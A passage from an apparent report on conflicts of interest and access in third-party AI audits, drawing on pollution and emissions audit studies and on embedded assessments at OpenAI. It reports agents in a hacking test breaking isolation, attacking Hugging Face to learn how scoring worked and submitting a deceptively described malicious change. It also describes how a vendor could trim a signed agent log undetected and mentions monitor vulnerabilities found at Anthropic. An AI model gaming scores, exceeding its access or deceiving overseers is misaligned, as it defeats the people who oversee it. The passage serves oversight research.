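| Choice of assessor | The developer can shop for a lenient one | The developer chose alone, or changed assessors after a bad report |
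| Scope | Nobody asks the awkward question | A list of excluded topics, and the name of whoever wrote it |
| Future access | A damaging report may be the assessor's last | No law or contract guarantees another visit |
| Earlier work on the controls | The assessor marks her own work | Past invoices for advice, design or training |
| Movement of staff | People go easy on former colleagues and future employers | Recent jobs, open job offers and shares held by the team |
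| Shared models and tools | The assessor's software misses what the developer's software misses | Names and versions of the models used in the assessment, or a refusal to give them |

Different parties can pay the assessor, choose it and agree the scope, but people tend to treat these as one conflict because a developer that pays usually does all three. For example, a regulator could choose the assessor and bill the developer, or a charity could pay for an assessment whose questions the developer wrote. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, surveyed audit systems in finance, health, environmental protection and other fields, and found wide differences in who selects auditors, who pays them and what access they get. They also cite the hiring-software company HireVue as a case where a company controlled the publication of a consultant's audit.

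A buyer can gauge how much an assessor depends on future access by asking what would happen to it if the developer cut off contact. Buck, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, writes that losing official relationships with developers would disappoint Redwood but not threaten its existence. It would threaten the existence of an evaluator whose whole programme relies on access to unreleased models.

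### The Gujarat experiment

Biased auditing is hard to study because a clean report may mean either a clean company or an obliging auditor. In *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) distinguished between the two by having engineers repeat auditors' measurements in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India.

Gujarat's High Court introduced environmental audits in 1996. Plants likely to pollute heavily had to hire and pay an outside auditor, who visited three times a year, sampled the air and waste water, and sent the results to the plant and the state's pollution control board. Audit teams needed relevant degrees and had to be recertified every two years, and a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. The board could disqualify an auditor for inaccurate reports, and it could close a plant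 or cut off its water and electricity.

Even so, regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (then about $510) for an audit. A thorough audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors had probably skipped some measurements. Many of the auditors with the best reputations had cut back or closed their audit business because they couldn't produce accurate reports at a profit. The plants had no reason to want a good audit, although, unlike Akerlof's car buyers, they may have been able to recognise quality.

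The experiment covered 473 small and medium-sized plants, most of them textile works, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. In 2009 and 2010, 240 of them went on choosing and paying their own auditors. For the other 233, picked at random, the researchers changed the rules:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
- They had independent technical staff repeat the measurements from a random 20% of the auditors' visits, typically about a week later.
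- In the second year they also tied pay to accuracy, from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate third of auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate.

Under the old rules, 29% of audit reports falsely put pollution below the legal limit, according to J-PAL's *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India*, a summary by the research network behind the study. The new rules cut that rate by 23 percentage points, to about 6%. For particulates (soot and dust), auditors hired by the plants reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit, when 59% actually did. Of every 100 plants, 93 passed and at least 52 of those should have failed, so a pass was more likely to be wrong than right. Auditors also put nearly three-quarters of plants just below the limit, where the repeat measurements found only 19%.

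Some firms audited plants under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more accurately under the new ones, so Gujarat could get better audits from the auditors it already had. J-PAL's *Improving Industrial Pollution Regulations in India* reports that by the end, their readings were on average statistically indistinguishable from the true values, though they still bunched slightly below the limit.

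Plants responded to the new rules by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower, which J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports as a 28% cut. Biochemical oxygen demand, a measure of organic waste in water, was roughly 150 milligrams per litre instead of 300. Average particulates fell from over 250 parts per million to under 200, still above the limit of 150. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, probably because the board reserved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit.

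The experiment cannot separate the effects of random assignment, central payment, repeat measurements and a fee nearly twice the market average, because all four began together at the same plants. The accuracy bonus started a year later, so comparing the two years gives some idea of its effect, although by then the auditors had also had a year to get used to the repeat measurements. The experiment doesn't show whether taking away plants' choice of auditor mattered more than paying auditors enough to do the tests, so a regulator that copied only the cheapest part might get very little benefit.

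Increasing inspections alone seems to have had less effect. In a parallel trial, the researchers more than doubled government inspections at a randomly chosen half of a larger group of plants. The board cited those plants for more violations but imposed few extra costly penalties, and in a preliminary analysis pollution did not fall by a statistically significant amount.

3ie, which funded the evaluation, reports that the board's leadership later approved changes to the audit scheme on the researchers' advice. It is less clear how far the lesson applies to AI. Gujarat's board could shut a plant, and few AI regulators have comparable powers. Repeating an AI evaluation is also harder than sampling smoke again a week later, because it requires the same version of the system, the same harness and comparable test items.

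### When customers can choose their inspector

Fixing the assessor's fee may achieve little if the customer can still go elsewhere. New York State sets the price of a vehicle emissions test. When *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million tests at 11,423 licensed stations, the price was about $27 around New York City and $11 in the rest of the state. With prices fixed, stations could still compete on leniency. Motorists whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same station the next year. Most stations also sell repairs and servicing, so losing a customer could cost them far more than the test fee.

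Each additional rival within 0.2 miles raised a car's chance of passing by about 0.09 percentage points, after adjustment for mileage, age, make, model and neighbourhood. Because only 7% of cars failed, one more rival meant a pass for roughly one in every hundred cars that would otherwise have failed. Pass rates kept rising up to the sixth rival.

Bennett and colleagues could not assign competitors at random, and districts with many stations may differ from those with few in ways they could not measure. However, they could compare against stations that serve only their owner's fleet, such as those of utilities and city agencies, and these did not become more lenient when many other stations were nearby. The effect of competition was also stronger for older cars, whose results are easier to fake, and at newly opened stations, which need customers most.

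All of these stations held licences, and the state was checking them. In 2010 it carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover audits, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109. A market of accredited AI assessors could have the same weakness. A choice of many firms should lower prices, but it also gives a developer more chances to find a lenient one. Assessors trying to enter the market have the strongest reason to be lenient.

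### Grading independence when AI does the checking

Suppose a company's purchasing agent is an AI system that acts through software tools with little supervision. A supplier hides an instruction in an invoice, and the agent follows it and ignores a discrepancy. An auditor with no financial tie to the company may still find nothing if she checks the invoices with a second agent built on the same model, because the same trick works on both.

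To cover such cases, *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, September 2026) sets out a protocol that grades an audit from 0 to 3 on each of three scales: principal, substrate and evidence. The principal is whoever controls the auditor, and the substrate is the models, tools, safeguards and hosting that a system depends on.

| Grade | Principal | Substrate | Evidence |
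|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators review their own work | Same model family and version, same tools and hosting | The agent's own account |
| 1 | Another team in the same reporting line | Different model version, but shared tools, safeguards or hosting | Logs that the provider controls |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited company hires and pays | Different model family, vendor and tools; at most a shared cloud | Signed logs with an outside witness, so that later changes show |
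| 3 | An auditor whom a regulator, insurer or other third party appoints and pays, with enforceable access | No shared AI component, or fixed checks that outsiders can repeat | Records made inside secure hardware, so that even the provider cannot invent them |

The overall grade is the lowest of the three, because one weakness is enough to undermine an audit. A captured auditor will sign anything, and an honest one cannot detect a shared flaw or a forged log. Ghanem and Al-Bander do not count unknown software as independent, so if either side does not disclose which models and safeguards were running, the substrate grade can be no higher than 1. They let AI systems gather evidence and suggest hypotheses at any grade, but they require a named human with the authority to withhold the audit opinion to issue it.

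Shared software weakens a review because reviewers from the same model family can miss the same faults. Suppose an agent misses 100 faults and a reviewer from its model family misses 90 of them. The reviewer catches ten, and if an internal team reports 60% of those, the company learns of only six. Hiring more reviewers of the same kind barely helps. If shared flaws hide a fraction γ of all faults from everyone, and each reviewer independently misses a fraction *q* of the rest, then *k* reviewers all miss a fault with probability γ + (1 − γ)*q*ᵏ. Extra reviewers reduce only the second term, so the probability never falls below γ. Switching vendors only partly solves the problem. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a finding that nine AI judges from seven model families were equivalent to about two independent ones.

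In Ghanem and Al-Bander's model, an outside firm that uses the audited company's own model family finds 8.9% of the missed faults in the category where it does worst. An in-house team with different software and secure records finds 51.6%. Hiring an outside firm can be a poor use of money if it uses the same tools as the company. These percentages follow from values that Ghanem and Al-Bander chose, and nobody has yet measured them in real audits. With other plausible values, the number of faults in the example ranges from two to sixteen instead of six. A replication of their study also found that γ might be much smaller than they estimated.

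The single overall grade can also mislead. The in-house team gets only a 1 overall, yet in the model it does better than an audit that scores 2 on every scale, so readers should ask for all three scores. As worded, the grades also omit several ties that could compromise an assessor's independence. For example, an auditor appointed by an insurer could score 3 for principal even if she had helped design the agent's safeguards the year before.

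### METR and the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI tested tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks. It meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages. Some 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked. OpenAI invited three outsiders to study the agents' behaviour, two from METR and one from Redwood Research working under contract to METR. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises and published their findings on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

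METR took no payment, in line with its standard policy, but it used about $400,000 worth of free credits for OpenAI's models. The AI Evaluator Forum's rule against payments that depend on findings would not have prevented this, because METR got the credits whatever it found. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and they used the credits to have GPT-5.6 Sol do much of the reading. This reliance was a larger problem than the free credits themselves, because agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack.

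The investigators acknowledge the risk. In one episode, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository, with a harmless-sounding description. The Sol agent that summarised the episode did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked for another review, a different analysis agent suggested that the summary might have been too harsh. The investigators noticed no case of Sol lying, but they write that they were "not robust to the possibility that these agents were deceptive" and might have missed it.

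In their defence, no team of three could have read so much material in six days. But they could easily have had another vendor's model check a sample of the transcripts. OpenAI might have objected to sending confidential material to a competitor, but running an open-weight model on OpenAI's own computers would have avoided that problem.

The terms of the investigation show other ties. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had asked for, and left out the company's safeguards, its internal inquiry and its planned fixes. OpenAI could redact any non-public information except an outline of the scope and terms. The investigators state at the top of the report that, apart from the redactions they point out, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They add in a footnote that METR's work relies on good relationships with companies. They worried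 that a damaging report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again, and this affected some of their judgement calls in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. They stand by their conclusions, but readers cannot tell which sentences would otherwise have been harsher.

OpenAI first gave the assessors about 285 transcripts that it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out the limits of that selection, it supplied 1,196 found with a simpler and broader search. The assessors then tried to trace each of 100 randomly chosen messages to the agent that wrote it, and concluded that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages.

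On Ghanem and Al-Bander's scales, the investigation scores 2 for principal. METR is a separate organisation, but no third party appointed it or gave it enforceable access. The investigation scores 0 for substrate where Sol analysed its own transcripts, and at most 1 where Sol analysed the unreleased OpenAI model that drove most of the attack. It scores 1 at best for evidence, because OpenAI supplied the logs and the investigators couldn't inspect the systems that held them. The overall grade is therefore 0.

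That is a harsh result for a report that was unflattering to OpenAI, and it does not apply equally to every finding. Wherever a person checked a passage against the original transcript, the shared-software problem goes away and the grade rises to 1. Readers can trust those passages more than episodes they know only through Sol's summaries. METR's involvement is also not evidence for the company's own account. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says METR and Redwood's work informed its analysis, but the investigators did not see that report before publication or check its claims.

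### Remedies and their costs

If assessors are paid from a central fund, their next fee doesn't depend on what they last reported. In Gujarat, proper audits cost roughly $400 more per plant per year than the old ones, and repeat measurements added another $180. Duflo and colleagues valued the resulting fall in pollution at about $7,275 per plant, but they thought the estimate was too rough to rule out no net benefit. They proposed financing the fund by charging the audited plants. Companies would still pay for their audits but could no longer withhold payment from an auditor they dislike.

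An AI fund would need far more money per assessment. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) cites METR's $400,000 of computing alongside a bill that the state's legislature passed in August to certify independent verification organisations by January 2028. Certification does not pay for computing, and an assessor with no budget for it will have to accept computing from the developer. A levy could cover the cost, but someone has to decide how to set it. A flat charge would fall hardest on small developers, while a charge in proportion to size would give the largest ones a strong reason to lobby over how the fund spends the money.

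Random assignment stops companies from shopping for a lenient assessor, but it requires a supply of interchangeable assessors. In Gujarat, more auditors volunteered than the experiment could use, and they all took the same kinds of samples. Few organisations can assess frontier AI (OpenAI named four as its first on-site assessors), and a team that is good at biosecurity may be unable to test a claim about hacking. A regulator could choose at random from those qualified to test a particular claim, but with only two or three candidates, the developer could make a good guess at which one it would get. Random assignment should work better for hiring tools, since more firms can compare interview rates.

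Rotation, a limit on how long one assessor may serve, does not by itself ensure independence. Gujarat already had a three-year limit when 29% of its reports were false. A company that must change assessors can pick another obliging one, and each change loses what the old team had learned about the system. Rotation makes more sense when someone other than the company picks the successor.

A cooling-off period bars people from assessing a company they recently worked for, or from joining one they recently assessed. It would address Bak-Coleman's complaint that a check on current employment misses recent jobs and pending offers. It would also exclude experts, because many of the people who know how frontier models are trained learned it by training them. A narrower rule could bar former employees only from assessing systems they had worked on, though some would still have friends at the company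 or own shares in it.

Disclosure is the easiest remedy and the only one an assessor can adopt alone. It works best when it is specific, as with METR's estimate of its credits. But the tie remains, and readers have to correct for it, though they rarely know by how much.

One objection to all these remedies is that the most independent assessor may know the least. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, a government body, regularly tested facial recognition software for years without measuring differences between demographic groups, though it was free of commercial pressure. Raji and colleagues recount that it began measuring them only after Gender Shades, an audit by an outside group, the Algorithmic Justice League. A regulator with little inside knowledge may also end up relying on the company's own data, as Raji and colleagues say the US Food and Drug Administration has largely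 done with AI medical devices.

Dividing the work between organisations can help. Buck distinguishes generating facts, for example by attacking a safeguard, from analysing the evidence as a whole, and doubts that one organisation should necessarily do both. Specialists with some ties to the developer could run the tests and disclose those ties. An organisation with no such ties could then judge the results and have another team repeat a random share of the tests, much as the engineers in Gujarat did. It would still depend on the specialists to notice what was worth testing.

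The hospital group buying a hiring tool cannot set up a fund or a levy, but it can choose the assessor itself, agree a fixed fee in advance and ask the vendor to take that amount off the price. It can also set aside money for a second team to repeat a fifth of the tests. This costs more than accepting the vendor's certificate, and it gives the assessor a reason to please the hospital group, whose managers may already have decided to buy the tool.

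## Getting the access and records an assessor needs

The hospital group can pay for a second team, but that team still needs the vendor to provide a working copy of the tool and records of how it treated real applicants. The conclusions an assessor can draw depend on what she was able to see.

Assessors distinguish three grades of access to a model. With black-box access, they send requests and read the answers, as a customer would. Grey-box access adds some of the internals or some control over the safeguards, such as a switch that turns a filter off. White-box access covers the model's full internals, including its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Internal documents and staff interviews provide evidence about the company that assessors can't get from the model alone.

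| Access | A claim it can settle | A claim it cannot settle |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | With its filter on, this version answers fewer than 1% of harmful requests | The model refuses most harmful requests even without the filter |
| Grey-box | The model refuses most harmful requests even without the filter | It would still refuse after a thief retrained it on 100 harmful examples |
| White-box | It still refuses after retraining on these 100 harmful examples | The company repeats this check before every release |
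| Internal documents | Company rules require the check before every release | Staff do the check properly when a deadline is close |
| Staff interviews | The people who run the check know how to stop a release | They have never let a bad release through |

Black-box and grey-box testing, the first two rows, can produce very different results. Suppose one assistant's model refuses 90% of harmful requests, and its filter stops 90% of the rest. A second assistant's model refuses none, but its filter stops 99%. A black-box tester would measure a 1% failure rate for both. If a business customer buys each model without its filter, the first fails on 10% of harmful requests and the second on all of them. A grey-box tester could find this difference with a few dozen requests.

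Some claims are not about the product a customer sees. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, because the attack happened much earlier in development. Apollo, which studies whether AI systems secretly work against their developers, adds that many risks depend on a company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model. Apollo was seeking this kind of work when it published the paper, but an early trial supports its argument. In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks trying to get past some of the systems that monitor AI agents inside Anthropic and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. Customers could not have looked for them, because those monitors are not part of any product.

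*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes METR's trial as the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems. In an embedded assessment, outsiders get employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents, usually in its offices. Bank supervisors and nuclear inspectors already work on site in a similar way.

### Four levels of assurance

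Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of frontier developers. At higher levels, auditors have more access to the company and rely less on trust.

| Level | What the auditor examines | What still rests on the company's word | Recommended for |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system | Much of the information | All frontier developers, as a starting point |
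| AAL-2 | More non-public information, and risks across the company | Less than at AAL-1 | The most advanced developers, as a near-term goal |
| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Fewer assumptions again | Trials only; not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | The same range, with enough evidence to rule out serious deception | Nothing that could hide a serious deception | Later trials; not yet feasible |

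Suppose a developer claims to monitor every AI agent that works inside the company. An auditor at AAL-1 might test the monitor and accept the company's list of monitored agents. At AAL-2 she might compare that list with deployment records and interview the engineers. At AAL-4 she would have to show that the company could not have hidden a group of unmonitored agents from her. Because this is much harder, Brundage and colleagues call for research before anyone requires AAL-4. They describe AAL-1 as the peak of practice in January 2026, so even the recommended starting point would be a step up for most developers.

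Brundage and colleagues give less weight to how long an audit takes than to how long its result stays valid. A change to the model, the surrounding software or users' behaviour can make a correct conclusion misleading within days or weeks. They therefore want findings to lapse automatically when a key assumption stops being true. Auditors would review slow-changing matters such as governance periodically, return after a major release or serious incident, and use automated monitoring for whatever changes daily.

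Developers have several reasons to resist providing this access and these records. The most obvious is secrecy, since an auditor who learns how a company trains its models could take that knowledge to a competitor. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting only part of the audit team see the most sensitive material, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. They also suggest having AI systems summarise material that is too sensitive to share. But AI summaries can mislead, as GPT-5.6 Sol's did in METR's investigation, so having a small team read the originals is safer, though slower.

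Giving outsiders access can also make a company less secure, because each extra person or connection gives thieves another way in. Charnock and colleagues reply that on-site work allows stronger physical controls than remote access does. They concede that on-site assessors will come across more secrets by accident, and recommend vetting and supervising them, keeping them away from unrelated work, limiting what they take off site, and imposing cooling-off periods.

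Audits take up engineers' time and may delay other work. Charnock and colleagues suggest reducing this burden with standard contracts and a dedicated contact at the company. Brundage and colleagues note that companies already open their records to financial auditors, potential buyers and the security testers they hire. But a company that shows its books to a buyer expects a sale, whereas an AI audit may only delay a launch. This is presumably why Brundage and colleagues also want government purchasers to require audits and governments to clarify how insurance covers AI risks.

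Auditors are also scarce, and few could cover a whole frontier company alone. Brundage and colleagues propose consortia, subcontracting and a programme to accredit auditors. They admit that it will be hard to add auditors quickly without lowering quality. Several of the group work for organisations that already do such assessments, including METR, Apollo and the nonprofit research lab Transluce, so they know the difficulties but also stand to benefit from demand for audits.

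Charnock and colleagues also raise the concern that assessors will uncover improprieties and expose the developer to lawsuits or bad publicity. They suggest clear procedures for publication, redaction and court-ordered disclosure. These procedures can prevent surprises but cannot remove the risk, because an assessment that could never produce embarrassing findings would have little value.

### When a claim about an agent is auditable

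Access is of little use if nobody kept the right records. This is a particular problem for AI agents, which send emails, move files and spend money, often leaving no trace outside their own logs. The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to be capable of automatic logging. These duties begin in December 2027 for some uses and August 2028 for others. However, *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) points out that the Act does not specify which records would settle a particular claim.

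Zhao calls a claim about an agent auditable when someone has fixed four things before anyone reaches a verdict:

1. the policy the agent is supposed to follow, including its version
2. the actions and the period the claim covers
3. the records that would settle the claim, which the auditor must be able to obtain, and who writes each of them
4. the rule for deciding

Zhao's rule allows three verdicts on a claim that every action followed the policy. One proven violation contradicts the claim. To support it, the auditor needs evidence that the records cover every relevant action and that each action complied. Otherwise, the claim is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record.

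Suppose the hospital group's hiring tool becomes an agent that emails rejected applicants, and the vendor says "a recruiter approves every rejection". An auditable version of this claim might be: "From 1 to 31 March, the agent emailed a rejection only after a recruiter had approved it for that applicant, as version 3 of the policy requires." The vendor's agent writes one log. The hospital group's login server records approvals, and its mail gateway, which all outgoing email must pass through, records deliveries.

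Four rejections go out one morning:

| Email | Agent's log, as the vendor supplies it | Mail gateway | Approval log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Present | Delivered 9:02 | Approved 8:50 |
| 2 | Present | Delivered 9:15 | Approved 9:10 |
| 3 | Missing | Delivered 9:31 | No approval |
| 4 | Present | Delivered 9:40 | Approved 9:35 |

At first the auditor receives only the agent's log, which the vendor has signed as a whole. Each entry contains a *hash* of the one before it, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters that earlier entry. If someone only deleted the third entry, the fourth would still contain the third's hash, and the check would fail. But the vendor holds the signing key, so someone there could delete the third entry, recalculate the fourth so that it follows from the second, and sign the log again. The shortened log would then pass every check.

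The auditor would see the same log whether the agent sent only three emails, which would make the claim true, or also sent a fourth without approval, which would make it false. Since she cannot tell the two cases apart, she has to call the claim undecidable, even though every signature is valid.

She then obtains the gateway's records and finds the extra email. At least one rejection is missing from the agent's log, but recruiters sometimes use the same email account, so a person may have sent it. She can't tell whether the claim is true until she learns which program sent the email. If the agent sent it and the approval log is complete, that one email contradicts the claim for all of March.

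Zhao derives three conditions from cases like this one. The first is *coverage*, which requires evidence that no relevant action is missing from the records. A log that the agent does not write, such as the gateway's, can provide this evidence.

The second condition is *authorisation*. If a recruiter clicks "OK" in the agent's own chat window, the only record of her approval is one the agent wrote, and it may not show which applicant she meant. A separate system should record who approved what, including the details that determine the action's effect. One approval can cover a batch of emails if it lists the applicants, since requiring approval for each email may encourage people to click without reading. Even a perfect record cannot show that the recruiter understood what she was approving.

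Zhao's third condition is *completeness*, which an auditor has to check separately from tampering. The vendor could deposit each day's latest fingerprint with an outsider, which would expose any later attempt to trim the log but not an email that the agent never logged. In an experiment that Zhao cites, researchers planted 28 omissions and fabrications in agents' records. A hash chain on the log kept by the agent's own software caught none of them, while a log kept outside that software caught all 28.

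These conditions are necessary but not sufficient, and Zhao proves them only in a simplified model that assumes the second record-keeper is accurate and beyond the audited team's control. In Zhao's example, other departments of the same firm run the approval server and the mail gateway. Their records would help the firm's management check on the team behind the agent, but a regulator who distrusts the whole firm would need a record from outside it. Zhao made up the example's records for teaching and has not tested the method on a real agent.

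### Assuring an ordinary workplace system

Most organisations that buy or build AI are not frontier developers, and their assessors have more basic problems than forged logs. Kim and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University, designed an assurance process for such cases. It consists of four instruments:

- A responsibility matrix lists who should be involved at each stage of a system's life, from the first idea to monitoring in use. It covers leaders, designers, developers, deployers, users and the people the system affects.
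- An interview protocol contains questions for each of those groups.
- A maturity matrix grades each part of the work as lagging, basic, intermediate or industry-leading, with separate grades for the process and for its results.
- A report template combines the grades into an overall rating and recommends improvements.

One row of the maturity matrix covers whether the system fits the organisation's existing work. A team gets the lowest process grade if it never considered how staff do the job today, and the lowest outcome grade if the old way of working is better in every relevant respect. The overall rating has a bottom category for systems the assessor had too little access to evaluate. Other schemes could copy this category, which lets an assessor report a lack of access without passing or failing the system.

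Kim and colleagues tried the process on two systems, each at an organisation with more than 1,000 employees. The first was a tool for tagging business documents. The private firm that used it had already scrapped it, and the researchers interviewed four people who had worked on it. The second helped a public agency allocate housing assistance and was still in testing. The researchers interviewed seven people there, including three users.

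A leader at the firm said that the business had been eager to show it was "doing something in the AI domain", although there was little evidence that the project would work. The developers had not properly consulted the staff who would use the tool. A designer described the work as "building something that no one was asking for", and the tool never went into use. At the housing agency, a user wanted to know how the model affected people but had no way to find out. Three successive teams had worked on that system, so some knowledge was lost when earlier staff left, and people struggled to remember old decisions.

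None of these problems would have shown up in a test of the model's accuracy, and an assessor could have found several before anyone wrote code. Kim and colleagues conclude that an organisation that can afford only one assessment may gain most from doing it at the planning stage. For the hospital group, this would mean asking recruiters what they need before inviting vendors to bid.

But the trial was very small, with eleven interviews of one to two hours each, or 22 hours at most. Kim and colleagues interviewed nobody who had applied for housing assistance, and they did not collect the systems' data, performance results or documentation. By their own scale, this access was arguably inadequate. They also revised the process between the two trials, so the first trial helped shape the instruments and could not independently test them. They did not follow either organisation to see whether it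 improved.

The researchers recruited six outside experts, partly through their own contacts. The experts mostly thought the process was sound and usable, but they judged it from a ten-minute presentation. One, a lawyer at a large car company, could not "fathom" any organisation they had worked with submitting to third-party assurance. The accounting firm PwC, which could gain from a market in assurance, sponsored the university centre that helped fund the research.

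### OpenAI's embedded assessments

The dispute over OpenAI's on-site assessors goes back to promises made in September 2026. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators, an arrangement that Charnock and colleagues describe as ongoing. Sam Altman then pledged "employee-like access" at OpenAI.

Charnock and colleagues define that phrase fairly exactly. They say evaluators should have the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments, or as senior alignment researchers, and should get anything else they ask for unless the developer has a specific reason to refuse, which it should share with them. Charnock and colleagues also recommend continuous assessments, with a detailed public report at least every three months. Amodei's commitment to an ongoing arrangement is closer to this than a fixed-term pilot would be.

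OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, gives the first four assessors very different tasks:

| Assessor | Task | Known terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; selected released and unreleased models; two public reports |
| Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models | Monitoring and debugging a training run | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |
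| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | METR sets its own priorities within that run; a second assessment, of monitoring, is planned |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December; a handful of models, with their raw reasoning |

OpenAI's protocols cover the scope of the work, a secure on-site environment, disputes, conversations with employees, conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes how some of these protocols work in practice. Transluce accepts no payment, but OpenAI provides the computing resources, devices and workspace. OpenAI must approve Transluce's staff and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access during the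 assessment, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. The eventual report will list what Transluce requested, what OpenAI refused and how this affected the conclusions.

If Transluce and OpenAI disagree, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation. The committee will also receive the unredacted report. Transluce keeps editorial control of the public version, but OpenAI can request the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information. Apollo's terms are similar and explicitly bar OpenAI from requesting a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable.

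Goodfire's position is the hardest to reconcile with the AI Evaluator Forum's rule against other significant business with the company. Mowshowitz thinks its task looks much like contract work. He also cites a news report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal may be a sign of independence, but if a company that helps OpenAI debug its training later assessed the resulting model, it would be judging its own work. Goodfire's work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but readers can treat it as engineering help rather than an outside opinion.

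Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but its terms bar it from publishing any results about such models. Apollo had argued that some of the most severe risks arise during internal use, often long before release, so this restriction could matter more than ordinary redactions. The oversight committee will learn what the assessment finds about these models, for which embedded access matters most, but the public will not.

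Apollo also may not publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This rule is defensible because an engineer's casual remark may be wrong. But suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was off for a weekend. If the gap appears in a log, Apollo can report it. If the outage also stopped the logging, Apollo needs OpenAI's confirmation to report it. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo could disclose the refusal and explain how it limited its conclusions, but it could not tell readers about the outage.

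Critics say these arrangements fall far short of treating assessors like employees. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the scopes were very narrow and that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to staff. She argues that employees help assessors find their own blind spots. None of the four can read the company's internal Slack messages, where employees discuss their work. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee with something embarrassing to report is unlikely to want the company involved.

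Tomek Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, called Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to drop quietly. Korbak had inside knowledge but also a reason to resent OpenAI, which had by then fired him and two other employees who worked on safety. Transluce has no such grievance and hopes to continue working with OpenAI, but it also says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

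OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad of OpenAI says assessors are getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. A company that has never hosted such teams has good reason to start with a pilot. OpenAI and Transluce plan to follow theirs with a broader assessment in early 2027. None of this explains why Altman promised employee-like access before OpenAI had worked out whether it could provide it, or why OpenAI banned publishing results about internal models when it could have allowed publication after a delay.

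Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. It appeared seven weeks before the OpenAI pilot started. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that by 4 December Apollo was saying OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. Researchers at Nightingale said the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding.

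Zhao's distinction between supporting and contradicting a claim explains how that could happen. One of the four claims Apollo will assess is that OpenAI's models "have not attempted subversion during internal use". A single clear attempt in the records would contradict it. To support it, Apollo would need records of everything the models did inside the company, or at least a random sample large enough to put an upper limit on how common such attempts could be. For the first stage of Apollo's work, OpenAI is providing selected models and the behaviour that its own monitors flagged. If the evidence on internal use is equally selective, Apollo could disprove the claim but not confirm it, because its evidence would leave out any attempt the monitors missed.

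## Making someone answer for the findings

If Apollo did find a clear attempt at subversion in OpenAI's records, nothing would change until somebody at the company acted on it. A useful assurance scheme therefore also specifies who must respond to a finding, by when, and what happens if they don't.

### From a draft report to a sanction

The assessor found that the hiring tool turns away women returning from a career break. Even if the contract now gives the hospital group a right to her report, several more steps are needed before the finding helps applicants.

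The assessor starts with a draft that states the tool's version, the size of the disparity, the evidence and how serious she thinks the problem is. The vendor may press her to soften the conclusion or narrow the scope before anyone else reads it. Desai warns that even a well-designed repair process can fall short if the assessment does not accurately capture the original risk. The assessor can protect herself by sending the same dated draft to the vendor and the hospital group, so that any later changes are visible.

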